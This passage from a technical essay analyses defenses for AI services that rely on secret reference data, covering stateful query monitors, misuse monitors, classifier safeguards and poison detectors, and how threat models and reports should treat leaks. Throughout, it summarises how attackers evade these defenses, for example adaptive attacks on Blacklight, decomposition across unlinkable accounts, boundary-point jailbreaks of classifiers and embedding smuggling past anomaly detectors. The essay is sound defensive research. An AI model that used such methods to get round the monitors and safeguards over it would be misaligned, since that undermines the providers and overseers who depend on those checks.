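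Someone who plants poisoned data on public websites is in an even weaker position, because they see no verdicts and can't correct a mistake until the provider collects data again.

An attacker who can keep trying needs more queries when the reference set is secret, and those queries leave a record. This is probably the best argument for keeping the set private, as long as the provider monitors its records and the attacker has no good surrogate.

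### What a provider can count

The provider has to count alarms rather than close an account at the first one. With a false positive rate of 5%, closing accounts at the first alarm would shut out 40% of honest customers within ten uploaded examples. An honest customer who uploads 500 examples to the invented detector triggers about 25 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of five. If false alarms are independent, a limit of 45 would close the accounts of fewer than one in 10,000 such customers.

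When an attacker searches for the detector's boundary by repeated halving, about half of the uploads raise an alarm, so the attacker reaches the limit after about 90 uploads. Locating one reference example takes roughly 10,000 uploads even under ideal conditions, so the attacker would need about 114 accounts. Hiding 20 test uploads among 480 harmless ones would exceed the limit only about 2% of the time, but the attack would then need 25 times as many uploads.

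A provider can also look for queries that resemble earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced this approach for image classifiers. An attacker who alters an image step by step has to submit many similar versions of it. The defense measures the average distance from each new image to the 50 most similar ones from the same account, and closes the account if the average is too low. Standard attacks needed at least 288 accounts to produce one adversarial image, and the best adaptive attack needed 97. If the service stored queries for 100 hours and the attacker waited each time until they were deleted, that adaptive attack would take more than a year.

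Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) got lower numbers in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, where they tested the same defense against newer attacks that need far fewer queries. One attack that saw only the model's labels and had to produce a particular wrong label needed 21 accounts. Two attacks that could produce any wrong label needed two or three accounts each.

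They also broke Blacklight, which rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones from any account. Its developers had estimated that an attacker who waited for its daily memory reset would need about three years. Standard attacks never succeeded against it. Adaptive attacks used the rejections to learn how different each query had to be, and on each of three image datasets, at least one of them succeeded at least 99% of the time. For all the defenses tested, the extra queries cost $1 to $18.

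Blacklight's record of past queries is private data, and Blacklight's rejections leaked information about the rule that used that record. Pooling all users' queries also creates the privacy leak that Debenedetti and colleagues found.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing individual queries is unreliable, because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar and attackers can adjust theirs to stay just below the threshold. It proposes analyzing the history of queries as a whole. However, better comparison can help only to a limited extent. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper bounds on how many attacks stateful defenses can detect at a given false positive rate.

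*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that look for language model users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. A monitor that reads only a user's latest queries is easy to evade, because the attacker can fill its window with harmless ones. The paper's alternative keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the detection score from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding harmless queries still increased false positives considerably.

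Examining more traffic at once helps detect attacks diluted in this way. On five of Liu and colleagues' test pairs, when attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, their detector caught 1.2% of attacks in batches of 100 queries and 74.4% in batches of 1,500.

None of these monitors can catch someone who prepares an attack entirely on a surrogate and sends only the finished version.

### Which accounts belong together?

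Monitoring each customer works only if the provider knows which accounts the same person controls. The provider can link accounts by looking for shared payment cards or phone numbers, similar timing and network routes, and related requests, but attackers try to remove these connections.

The best evidence from deployed services concerns model copying, which AI companies call distillation. Like attackers seeking a provider's reference data, those copying a model need to send many queries unnoticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, an average of only about 670 per account.

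Anthropic said the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use (The Hacker News, 2026). But the accounts sending them were hard to eliminate. AI News reports that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), adds that attackers use several cloud providers and resellers, some of which obscure user details, and switch automatically when one route stops working. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes relay servers that also hide users' identities.

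Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied what happens when a service can't link an attacker's accounts at all. Their attacker divides a harmful task into harmless requests, sends them from separate accounts, and combines the answers elsewhere. They prove that the service can't distinguish this attacker from unrelated customers who ask the same things, because its records would be identical in both cases. In a test with one ordinary request for each attack request, even an ideal monitor had to block 25% of the ordinary requests to stop every harmful task.

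Real monitors did worse. Sun and colleagues allowed them to block at most 1% of the matching ordinary requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten monitoring policies either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider also needs safeguards such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers.

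Attackers who search for a classifier's weaknesses are easier to notice because their queries get flagged. The automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers caused many flags, so *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) recommends monitoring queries in batches.

Providers have recently had some success in protecting their secrets. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, reports that the company stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity was in the first week of July, so the attempt may have gone unnoticed for weeks.

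Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. The figure covers all the new methods together, so it doesn't show how much monitoring contributed.

The exchanges left after a cut could still be enough for other attacks. In spring 2026, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of using about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). A 90% cut would leave 2.9 million exchanges, more than the 660,000 queries used in the attack on Anthropic's classifiers. A 99% cut would leave 288,000, fewer than that attack took.

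### Replacing the data before an attack finishes

A provider can also replace its secret data regularly (rotation). Suppose an attack needs 660,000 queries and each account may send 1,000 a day. Ten accounts would then need 66 days, and a hundred would need under seven. The provider has to replace the data before the attack finishes.

If checking a new reference set takes one person four weeks, an attacker with 24 accounts can finish first. To stay ahead of 100 accounts, a provider would need a new set every six days and four people checking examples every day. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to people linked to Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, so an operation of that size could send 660,000 queries in about a day. Each account averaged only 26 exchanges a day, so a daily limit of 1,000 per account wouldn't have slowed the campaign. A provider would probably have to generate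 its data to replace it that quickly, as Anthropic does for its classifiers.

Rotation works better alongside monitoring. A service that receives ten million queries a day might normally flag 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If an attack takes 660,000 queries and half of them raise flags, spreading it over 66 days would double the daily total. Finishing in one day would add 330,000 flags, which would be hard to miss. The provider can detect the increase without linking any accounts, and can respond by replacing the secret data early. A slower attack is less visible, but rotation is more likely to interrupt it.

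All of this assumes that new data forces the attacker to start again. Rotation stops attacks that depend on particular examples, but fresh examples from the same distribution do little against an attack that works on the distribution. The provider described earlier draws 100 reference examples from a pool of 10,000. A harmful draft that is close to only one unusual example in the pool has a 1% chance of passing after the next draw. The earlier draft, which is close to 300 examples in the pool, keeps its 95% chance after every draw.

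The attack on Anthropic's classifiers may be closer to the second kind. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues built it using one question and found that it also worked on questions they hadn't used to develop it. They didn't test it against a classifier retrained on new data.

Each replacement is also another chance for poisoned data to get in. In the earlier example with 20 supposedly clean images and unreliable inspectors, each set had a 16% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. Over twelve monthly replacements, the chance that at least one set is contaminated rises to 88%, although each bad set is in use for only a month. Defenses like the traffic detector can't avoid some replacement, because ordinary traffic can change until the old reference data no longer represents it, as Liu and colleagues warn.

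### Limiting the damage from a leak

Several other measures make leaks slower, smaller or easier to notice. None of them hides what kind of data the provider uses.

| Measure | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser answers | Exact scores | Customers learn less about why an upload failed |
| Delayed answers | Data that an attacker has to find step by step | Honest customers wait too |
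| A different reference set for each customer | Other customers' sets when one leaks | Customers get inconsistent verdicts, and attackers can shop around |
| Splitting the data | The parts that didn't leak | More systems to run and secure |
| Planted markers | Nothing directly, but they can reveal a leak | Someone has to create, track and watch for them |

**Coarser and delayed answers.** A pass or an alarm reveals much less than a score, and adding noise hides more but lets some borderline uploads through. Delays slow a halving search because each step depends on the previous answer. If the provider answers once a day, an attacker who tests one point at a time needs 20 days for 20 halvings, even with many accounts. Testing 31 points at once narrows the range as much as five halvings, so the attacker could finish in four days with about six times as many queries. A fine-tuning service could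 probably make its customers wait a day, but a chatbot couldn't.

The provider can also delay bans so that their timing reveals less. In Chen and colleagues' defense, the timing of a ban could reveal about 5.6 bits of information about the hidden similarity measure. Waiting until the account's query count reaches the next power of two lowers this to at most 4.4 bits, but direct attacks might then need only half as many accounts.

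**Different reference sets.** Shumailov and colleagues suggested giving the mass-market and industrial versions of a product different secret settings, so that an attack on one wouldn't work on the other. With the three settings they tried, the defense detected one standard attack 94%, 92% and 61% of the time, so some customers could end up with a much weaker version.

Giving each customer of a fine-tuning service a separate set can help the attacker. Suppose each customer gets a different 100 examples from the pool of 10,000. A draft that passes only if the set includes one particular example has a 1% chance of passing in any one account. An attacker who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of passing in at least one, and may need only one harmful model. With a single shared set, the chance would stay at 1%. Separate sets therefore make more sense when opening accounts is difficult.

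**Splitting the data.** The provider could store the invented detector's 10,000 examples in five parts on separate systems. Each system returns the distance to its own nearest example, and the detector uses the smallest:

$$s(x) = \min\big(s_1(x), s_2(x), s_3(x), s_4(x), s_5(x)\big)$$

The verdicts are the same as before, and a leak from one system exposes only 2,000 examples. But those are enough for an attacker, because any draft close to one of them is certain to pass. The provider could require three of the five parts to contain a nearby example. It would then have to recalibrate the threshold, and would probably flag more unusual but harmless uploads.

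Splitting works better if the reference set contains known harmful examples and the detector flags anything close to them. The attacker then knows how to avoid 2,000 examples but can still be flagged for coming close to one of the other 8,000. In either case, the leaked part is a sample of the real data, which makes it a good basis for a surrogate.

Copying a dataset leaves no trace, so planting markers in it would help the provider detect a leak. A marker is an invented example that exists nowhere else. If it turns up online, or a customer uploads something very close to it, the data has probably leaked.

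If 100 of the 10,000 examples are markers, a thief who bases drafts on 50 random examples has a 39% chance of using at least one. The provider can raise this chance by placing markers near harmful material, where a thief is most likely to look. The detector then has to leave the markers out of its ordinary scoring, or they would help harmful uploads pass. A thief who uses the data only to build a surrogate may never reveal a marker, so not seeing one isn't good evidence that the data is safe.

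Markers can also identify the source of a leak. Ten markers, each present or absent, are enough to give 1,024 contractors different copies. Two contractors who compare copies could find and remove the markers that differ. The film studios' marking technique was designed to solve this problem, but it requires more markers.

### What secrecy costs everyone else

Keeping the data private also prevents outsiders from checking the defense. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw makes a system vulnerable whether or not anyone has published an attack on it. They add that relying on secrecy can create a false sense of security. Blacklight's record looked perfect until an outside team tested it with better attacks, and the team could do so because Blacklight's developers had published the method. Publication also helps other developers avoid the same mistake. But Hall and colleagues cite the security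 expert Bruce Schneier, who warns that openness improves security only if people actually study the system and its developers fix problems promptly.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes that affect particular groups. Suppose 2% of customers write in a language that is rare in the reference set, and the detector flags 20% of their harmless uploads but only 4.7% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 5%, as intended. But a customer in the smaller group who uploads 500 harmless examples would raise about 100 alarms, more than twice the limit of 45, and lose the account.

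That customer can't find out why. A useful explanation, such as which reference examples were closest, would reveal to an attacker what the provider wants to hide. The customer also can't show that the reference set is missing their language, because nobody outside the company can see the set. The provider may also miss the problem if it checks only the overall rate.

Publishing false positive rates by language and subject would expose this kind of error without revealing any examples. The provider could also let customers ask a person to review a blocked upload. Attackers could use these reviews to try to learn about the reference set, but a reviewer who judges only whether the upload is harmful, without consulting the set, reveals nothing about its contents.

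## What should an honest threat model assume?

A provider can keep its examples private and still tell outsiders how well its defense works against attackers who know different amounts about it. The labels white-box, gray-box and black-box are too coarse for this, because gray-box covers both an attacker who has only read a paper about the defense and one who has stolen half the reference set.

### Six levels of attacker knowledge

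The table uses six levels instead. Each attacker has everything that the attackers above have.

| Level | What the attacker has | Who might be at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No idea that the defense exists | Someone reusing an old attack |
| Method | The design, such as the embedding model and distance rule | Someone who has read a paper about the defense |
| Distribution | Data like the provider's, from public or similar sources | Someone who plants poisoned data on websites |
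| Verdicts | The defense's answers to a stated number of queries | A customer of a chatbot or fine-tuning service |
| Partial leak | Some of the private examples | A contractor who labeled part of the data |
| Full leak | All the private data, including the threshold | An insider, or an intruder who copied the files |

Real attackers don't always learn things in this order, since most customers see verdicts without knowing the method. But a provider that counts on customers never learning the method is relying on a secret design, so the threat model for a public service should assume attackers have reached at least the verdicts level.

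Someone who plants poisoned data on websites also has to act before the defender does. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that this gives the defender a significant advantage, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a new model on them.

The verdicts level needs to specify the number of attempts because attackers can try again. Even with an independent 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the share of attackers who never succeed during a session, instead of the share of attempts that fail. They also count how many honest users get through a session without a false alarm.

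*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) associates complete knowledge with an internal attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes such knowledge as extremely rare in practice, except perhaps among insiders. A provider should still plan for a full leak if many people handle its secret data, if replacing the data takes weeks, or if a single successful attack could do serious harm.

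It should also account for what else an attacker at this level could do. *VectorSmuggle* assumes an engineer who hides company secrets inside stored embeddings instead of simply taking the documents, on the grounds that security software inspects documents leaving the company but not embeddings. With the invented detector, an insider who can copy the reference set might also be able to switch the detector off, in which case no choice of reference data would help. The full-leak level best represents someone who has a copy of the data but no control over the system.

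### Why stopping an unaware attacker proves little

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defense. Carlini and David Wagner had used such attackers in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defenses failed even against them. The two now regret not making this explicit and ask others not to cite that paper to justify such tests.

A defense that fails against a fixed set of attacks is useless, but one that passes may have stopped only attacks that weren't designed to beat it. Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses that add instructions or markers to a model's prompt. Fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, but a search that adapted to the defenses raised it above 95% for both. A third defense, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to resist injected instructions. The adaptive search raised its attack success rate from a reported 2% to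 96%.

### Measuring the gain from secrecy

For any two levels, the gain from secrecy is

$$G = S_{\text{more}} - S_{\text{less}}$$

where S_more is the success rate of the attacker who knows more and S_less that of the attacker who knows less. Everything else has to be equal, including the harmful material, the number of queries, the computing time and the defense's false positive rate.

MELON, a defense that runs an AI agent a second time with a hidden request, provides one of the few real measurements of how much secrecy helps. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the defense and 76% when the attacker had none. The difference of 19 percentage points is the effect of hiding the whole design, not just the request. To measure the effect of hiding only the request, testers would have to give two attackers the paper and code but only one of them the request's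 wording.

The gain can be misleading without the two attack success rates used to calculate it. A defense whose rate rises from 5% to 10% when the secret leaks still works reasonably well. One whose rate rises from 90% to 95% has the same gain but was already failing before the leak, and MELON is closer to this case.

Both rates are also lower limits, because a better attack may exist. If testers put less effort into the less informed attacker's attack, they will underestimate S_less and overestimate the secret's value. A provider that wants to justify keeping its data private has an incentive to make this mistake, and may not notice it.

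If testers instead neglect the informed attacker, the measured gain can be negative. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion, meaning that a defense appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker. An informed attacker can always ignore the extra information, so a negative gain means the evaluation is incomplete. Testers can correct for this by counting every attack that works at one level of access as available at all higher levels. If an attack using 500 verdicts succeeds 20% of the time and one using the leaked data succeeds 12% of the time, the success rate for a full leak is at least 20%.

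Small tests can't measure small gains. If testers made 100 independent attempts at each level and got MELON's rates, the standard error of the gain would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{100} + \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}} \approx 0.048$$

The real gain could then plausibly be from 10 to 28 points. With so few attempts, a measured gain of five points would be hard to distinguish from zero.

### An anomaly detector that the attacker knows

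*VectorSmuggle* shows how much can change when the attacker knows the detector. It tested two standard anomaly detectors, Isolation Forest and One-Class SVM, which learn from clean embeddings, then score how unusual a new embedding looks.

It reports each result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered embedding looks more unusual than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 means detection is no better than chance. At 0, every altered embedding looks more normal than every clean one.

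The table shows the results when attackers could move each embedding by a distance of up to 0.5. The second column gives the cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings.

| Attack | Similarity to original | AUC of Isolation Forest | AUC of One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.894 | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| Designed against Isolation Forest | 0.970 | 0.103 | 0.383 |
| Designed against One-Class SVM | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

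A provider using One-Class SVM could have chosen a threshold that caught every embedding altered by random noise, with no false alarms. But if an attacker could compute the detector's scores, any threshold that caught some of the altered embeddings would also flag practically all the clean ones. The share of altered embeddings that got through would therefore rise from 0% to 100%.

That difference reflects two changes, because the attacker both gained knowledge of the detector and started trying to evade it, so it does not measure the gain from secrecy alone. An attacker with a surrogate would also try to evade the detector, but with less information. *VectorSmuggle* predicts that such an attack would do less damage but still weaken detection, and leaves the measurement to future work.

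The results suggest that hiding which of the two detectors is in use would help the provider little. The attack designed against One-Class SVM also reduced the AUC of Isolation Forest to zero, and the attack designed against Isolation Forest reduced the AUC of One-Class SVM to well below chance. The test doesn't show whether hiding the clean training data would help, because each attacker had a detector trained on the provider's data.

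The attack may also be easier to counter than it appears from these numbers. The similarities in the noise row match embeddings of length 1 that moved sideways by 0.5. The attack kept the similarity at 0.999, so it must either have used little of the permitted distance or have mostly changed the embeddings' length. If it changed their length, a provider could undo most of the attack by rescaling every embedding to length 1 before scoring it. *VectorSmuggle* also didn't check whether the embeddings that evaded detection could still carry hidden data.

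The paper's own proposal, VectorPin, attaches a cryptographic signature to each embedding so anyone can detect later changes. Its only secret is the signing key, and it still works if the attacker knows its design. But a signature can't show whether a customer's upload was harmful to begin with, only that nobody has altered the embedding since it was signed.

### Should every test assume a full leak?

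Researchers disagree about how much weight to give to tests against fully informed attackers.

Carlini and colleagues assume by default that attackers know everything about the defense. A defense that withstands such an attacker should also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse isn't true. Under this assumption, the provider doesn't have to guess what attackers know, and the result stays valid after a leak. *VectorSmuggle* similarly argues that anyone who needs lasting protection shouldn't rely on attackers being unable to query the detector.

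Nasr and colleagues also give their attackers a large computing budget. They don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of graphics cards can break it in a day. They encourage companies to give human testers details of every defense in the system, since automated attacks miss some weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

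In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers spend too much effort on attackers who rarely exist. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, they found tricks known for decades.

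"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" concludes that threat models should include costs, because real attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are therefore still valuable, since such attackers are more common. Of the 88 papers it reviews on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

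Others have made similar arguments:

- *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that outsiders can't see the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector and that such systems aren't designed for outsiders to query. It considers most defenses against gradient attacks in this field expensive for what they achieve.
- *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some supposedly real-world attacks without malice, which leaves it unclear who would want to do the same in practice.
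- *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that attacks using only a model's answers work less well on real cloud services than research papers suggest. Recent papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

This evidence is useful, but it can miss attacks that succeed unnoticed. The phishing sample included only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would have left out any phishing page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. The incident database can include only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

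Attackers with little knowledge of their target can also be very effective. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to evade a hidden phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their expertise in the subject. The third-place team submitted a solution first and the winning team last, so counting only queries leaves out any extra time the winners spent.

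*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) partly answers Apruzzese and colleagues. An attacker who can't compute gradients could try random changes and keep the ones that work best, and the paper assumes that this search would follow much the same strategy as its gradient attack. If so, knowing the model mainly makes the search faster, and a test that gives the attacker full knowledge shows what a patient attacker without it might eventually achieve.

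### What a full-leak test can miss

Gilmer and colleagues also show that a test can give the attacker complete knowledge but unrealistically narrow options. They examined a defense for classifying handwritten digits that nobody had broken under its own rules, which limited how much an attacker could change each pixel. When they ignored that limit and drew a line across the digit, they found an error within six queries half the time, without using the model's weights or training data.

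By their account, a real attacker often has no reason to keep changes small. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A threat model for the invented detector should likewise allow any upload that makes the trained model harmful, not only slight edits to known harmful examples.

Defending against strong attackers can also make a system worse for everyone else. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which an image classifier trained to resist attacks makes more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended one, so it is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, adds that it is usually too optimistic to assume attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are.

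### Why report several levels?

Reporting results at several levels would give both sides what they need. Suppose a provider tests two versions of its detector and gets these invented attack success rates:

| Level | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 8% | 16% |
| Verdicts (500 uploads) | 12% | 18% |
| Partial leak (1,000 examples) | 45% | 19% |
| Full leak | 80% | 20% |

Someone who looks only at the full leak would choose B, while someone who expects ordinary customers to attack would choose A. The full table shows that the choice depends on how likely a leak is. If p is the probability that attackers have all the data, and otherwise they see only verdicts, A and B let through the same share of attacks when

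$$0.12(1-p) + 0.80p = 0.18(1-p) + 0.20p$$

which gives a p of about 9%. Above that, B is the better choice. The provider still has to estimate p, and neither side's attack experiments can do that. It depends on how many people handle the data, how well the provider protects it and how long it stays in use.

Testing every level would be expensive, so it makes sense to start with the full leak. If a determined attacker with all the data succeeds only 5% of the time, less informed attackers are unlikely to do much better, and the provider can skip most of the other tests. If the attacker succeeds 80% of the time, the provider needs to know how much of that success requires the leaked data. The distribution and verdicts levels would be the most useful to test next, because attackers can reach them without stealing anything.

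### What to report

A useful report on a defense that relies on private data could fit on one page. Below is a possible version for SAGE, which removes poisoned images by comparing them with a few verified ones. The answers come from Han and colleagues, except for the estimate of 200 inspections.

| Question | Answer for SAGE |
|---|---|
| What is secret? | Which 22 training images the expert verified, and the weights of the feature extractor |
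| Who can see it? | The defender and the expert. The attacker made the two verified poisons but doesn't know which two the defender has |
| How would the defender replace it, and how fast? | By verifying new images, which might take about 200 inspections if 1% of the data is poisoned. Training a new extractor takes about 30 minutes |
| How many queries does the attacker get? | None. The attacker plants the poison once and sees no verdicts |
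| What is the attack success rate at each level? | Unaware: at most 5% for the three main attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 15% to 100% without a defense. Other levels: not measured |
| What fails if the secret leaks? | Unknown. The paper makes no claim about an attacker who knows the verified images |

This form makes the missing results easier to see than the paper's description of its attackers does. Two of the three main attacks assume that the attacker knows the pretrained network the victim will build on, but neither takes SAGE into account. A report should state separately what the attacker knows about the model and about the defense.

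Han and colleagues suggest an experiment that could fill in much of the table. They would modify an existing attack to penalize poison that lies too close to a verified set. Testers could run the modified attack once with the real 22 images and once with 22 similar images chosen by the attacker. If both attackers had the same extractor, the difference in attack success would be the gain from keeping the verified images secret. SAGE checks 50,000 images in four minutes, but each trial would also need new poison and a newly trained classifier.

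Carlini and colleagues say a legitimate secret must be easy for the defender to replace and impossible to discover through queries. The answers about replacement and queries let readers check these conditions. SAGE does fairly well on the second because its attacker gets no responses to queries. That would change if a provider cleaned the same attacker's data and retrained on it every month, since the attacker could see which poison had worked and adjust.

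### What guidance and the law ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers much of this list. The institute asks developers to start by stating what their safeguards must prevent, and recommends that they also state which attackers they are considering and what they assume about those attackers. Developers then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and decide whether the safeguards, evidence and plans are sufficient. The institute also wants outside parties to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

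It also lets developers withhold commercially sensitive details from some of those involved and publish a redacted version of their reasoning. The principles don't cover security measures against model theft, so a developer could follow them without considering the theft of a reference set. A statement of assumptions could close that gap if it listed who can see the private data.

A developer should retest a defense when circumstances change. The AI Security Institute lists newly discovered ways around safeguards among the outside developments that matter for its own testing. If a defense relies on private data, a suspected leak is an equally good reason to retest it.

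Some organizations are working on how to turn test results into decisions. The UK institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring ways to estimate the risk that remains after all safeguards, including infrastructure security, are in place. Such an estimate must include the probability of a leak, which determines which of detectors A and B is the better choice.

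Outside testers often get more access than an ordinary customer. AI companies give the UK institute access to their most advanced models for evaluation, according to the trade association techUK (2025). The institute attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers from accounts exempt from bans. That attack and Anthropic's public trial both gave testers generous access to the classifiers' verdicts, but neither used the classifiers' training data, so they don't measure what would happen if that data leaked.

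California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A provider could probably use the first two grounds to withhold its reference examples and threshold. Large developers must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but readers still wouldn't know whether those evaluators had the private data.

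The public may not learn much from failures either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from California's public records law. State officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

A provider could voluntarily publish most of the one-page report without revealing private examples. The attack success rates are the hardest part to publish. If a partial leak raised attack success from 12% to 45%, attackers would learn from the published result that stealing some of the data is worth the effort. The provider could first give the full results to outside evaluators, fix what it can, and publish the rates after replacing the defense.
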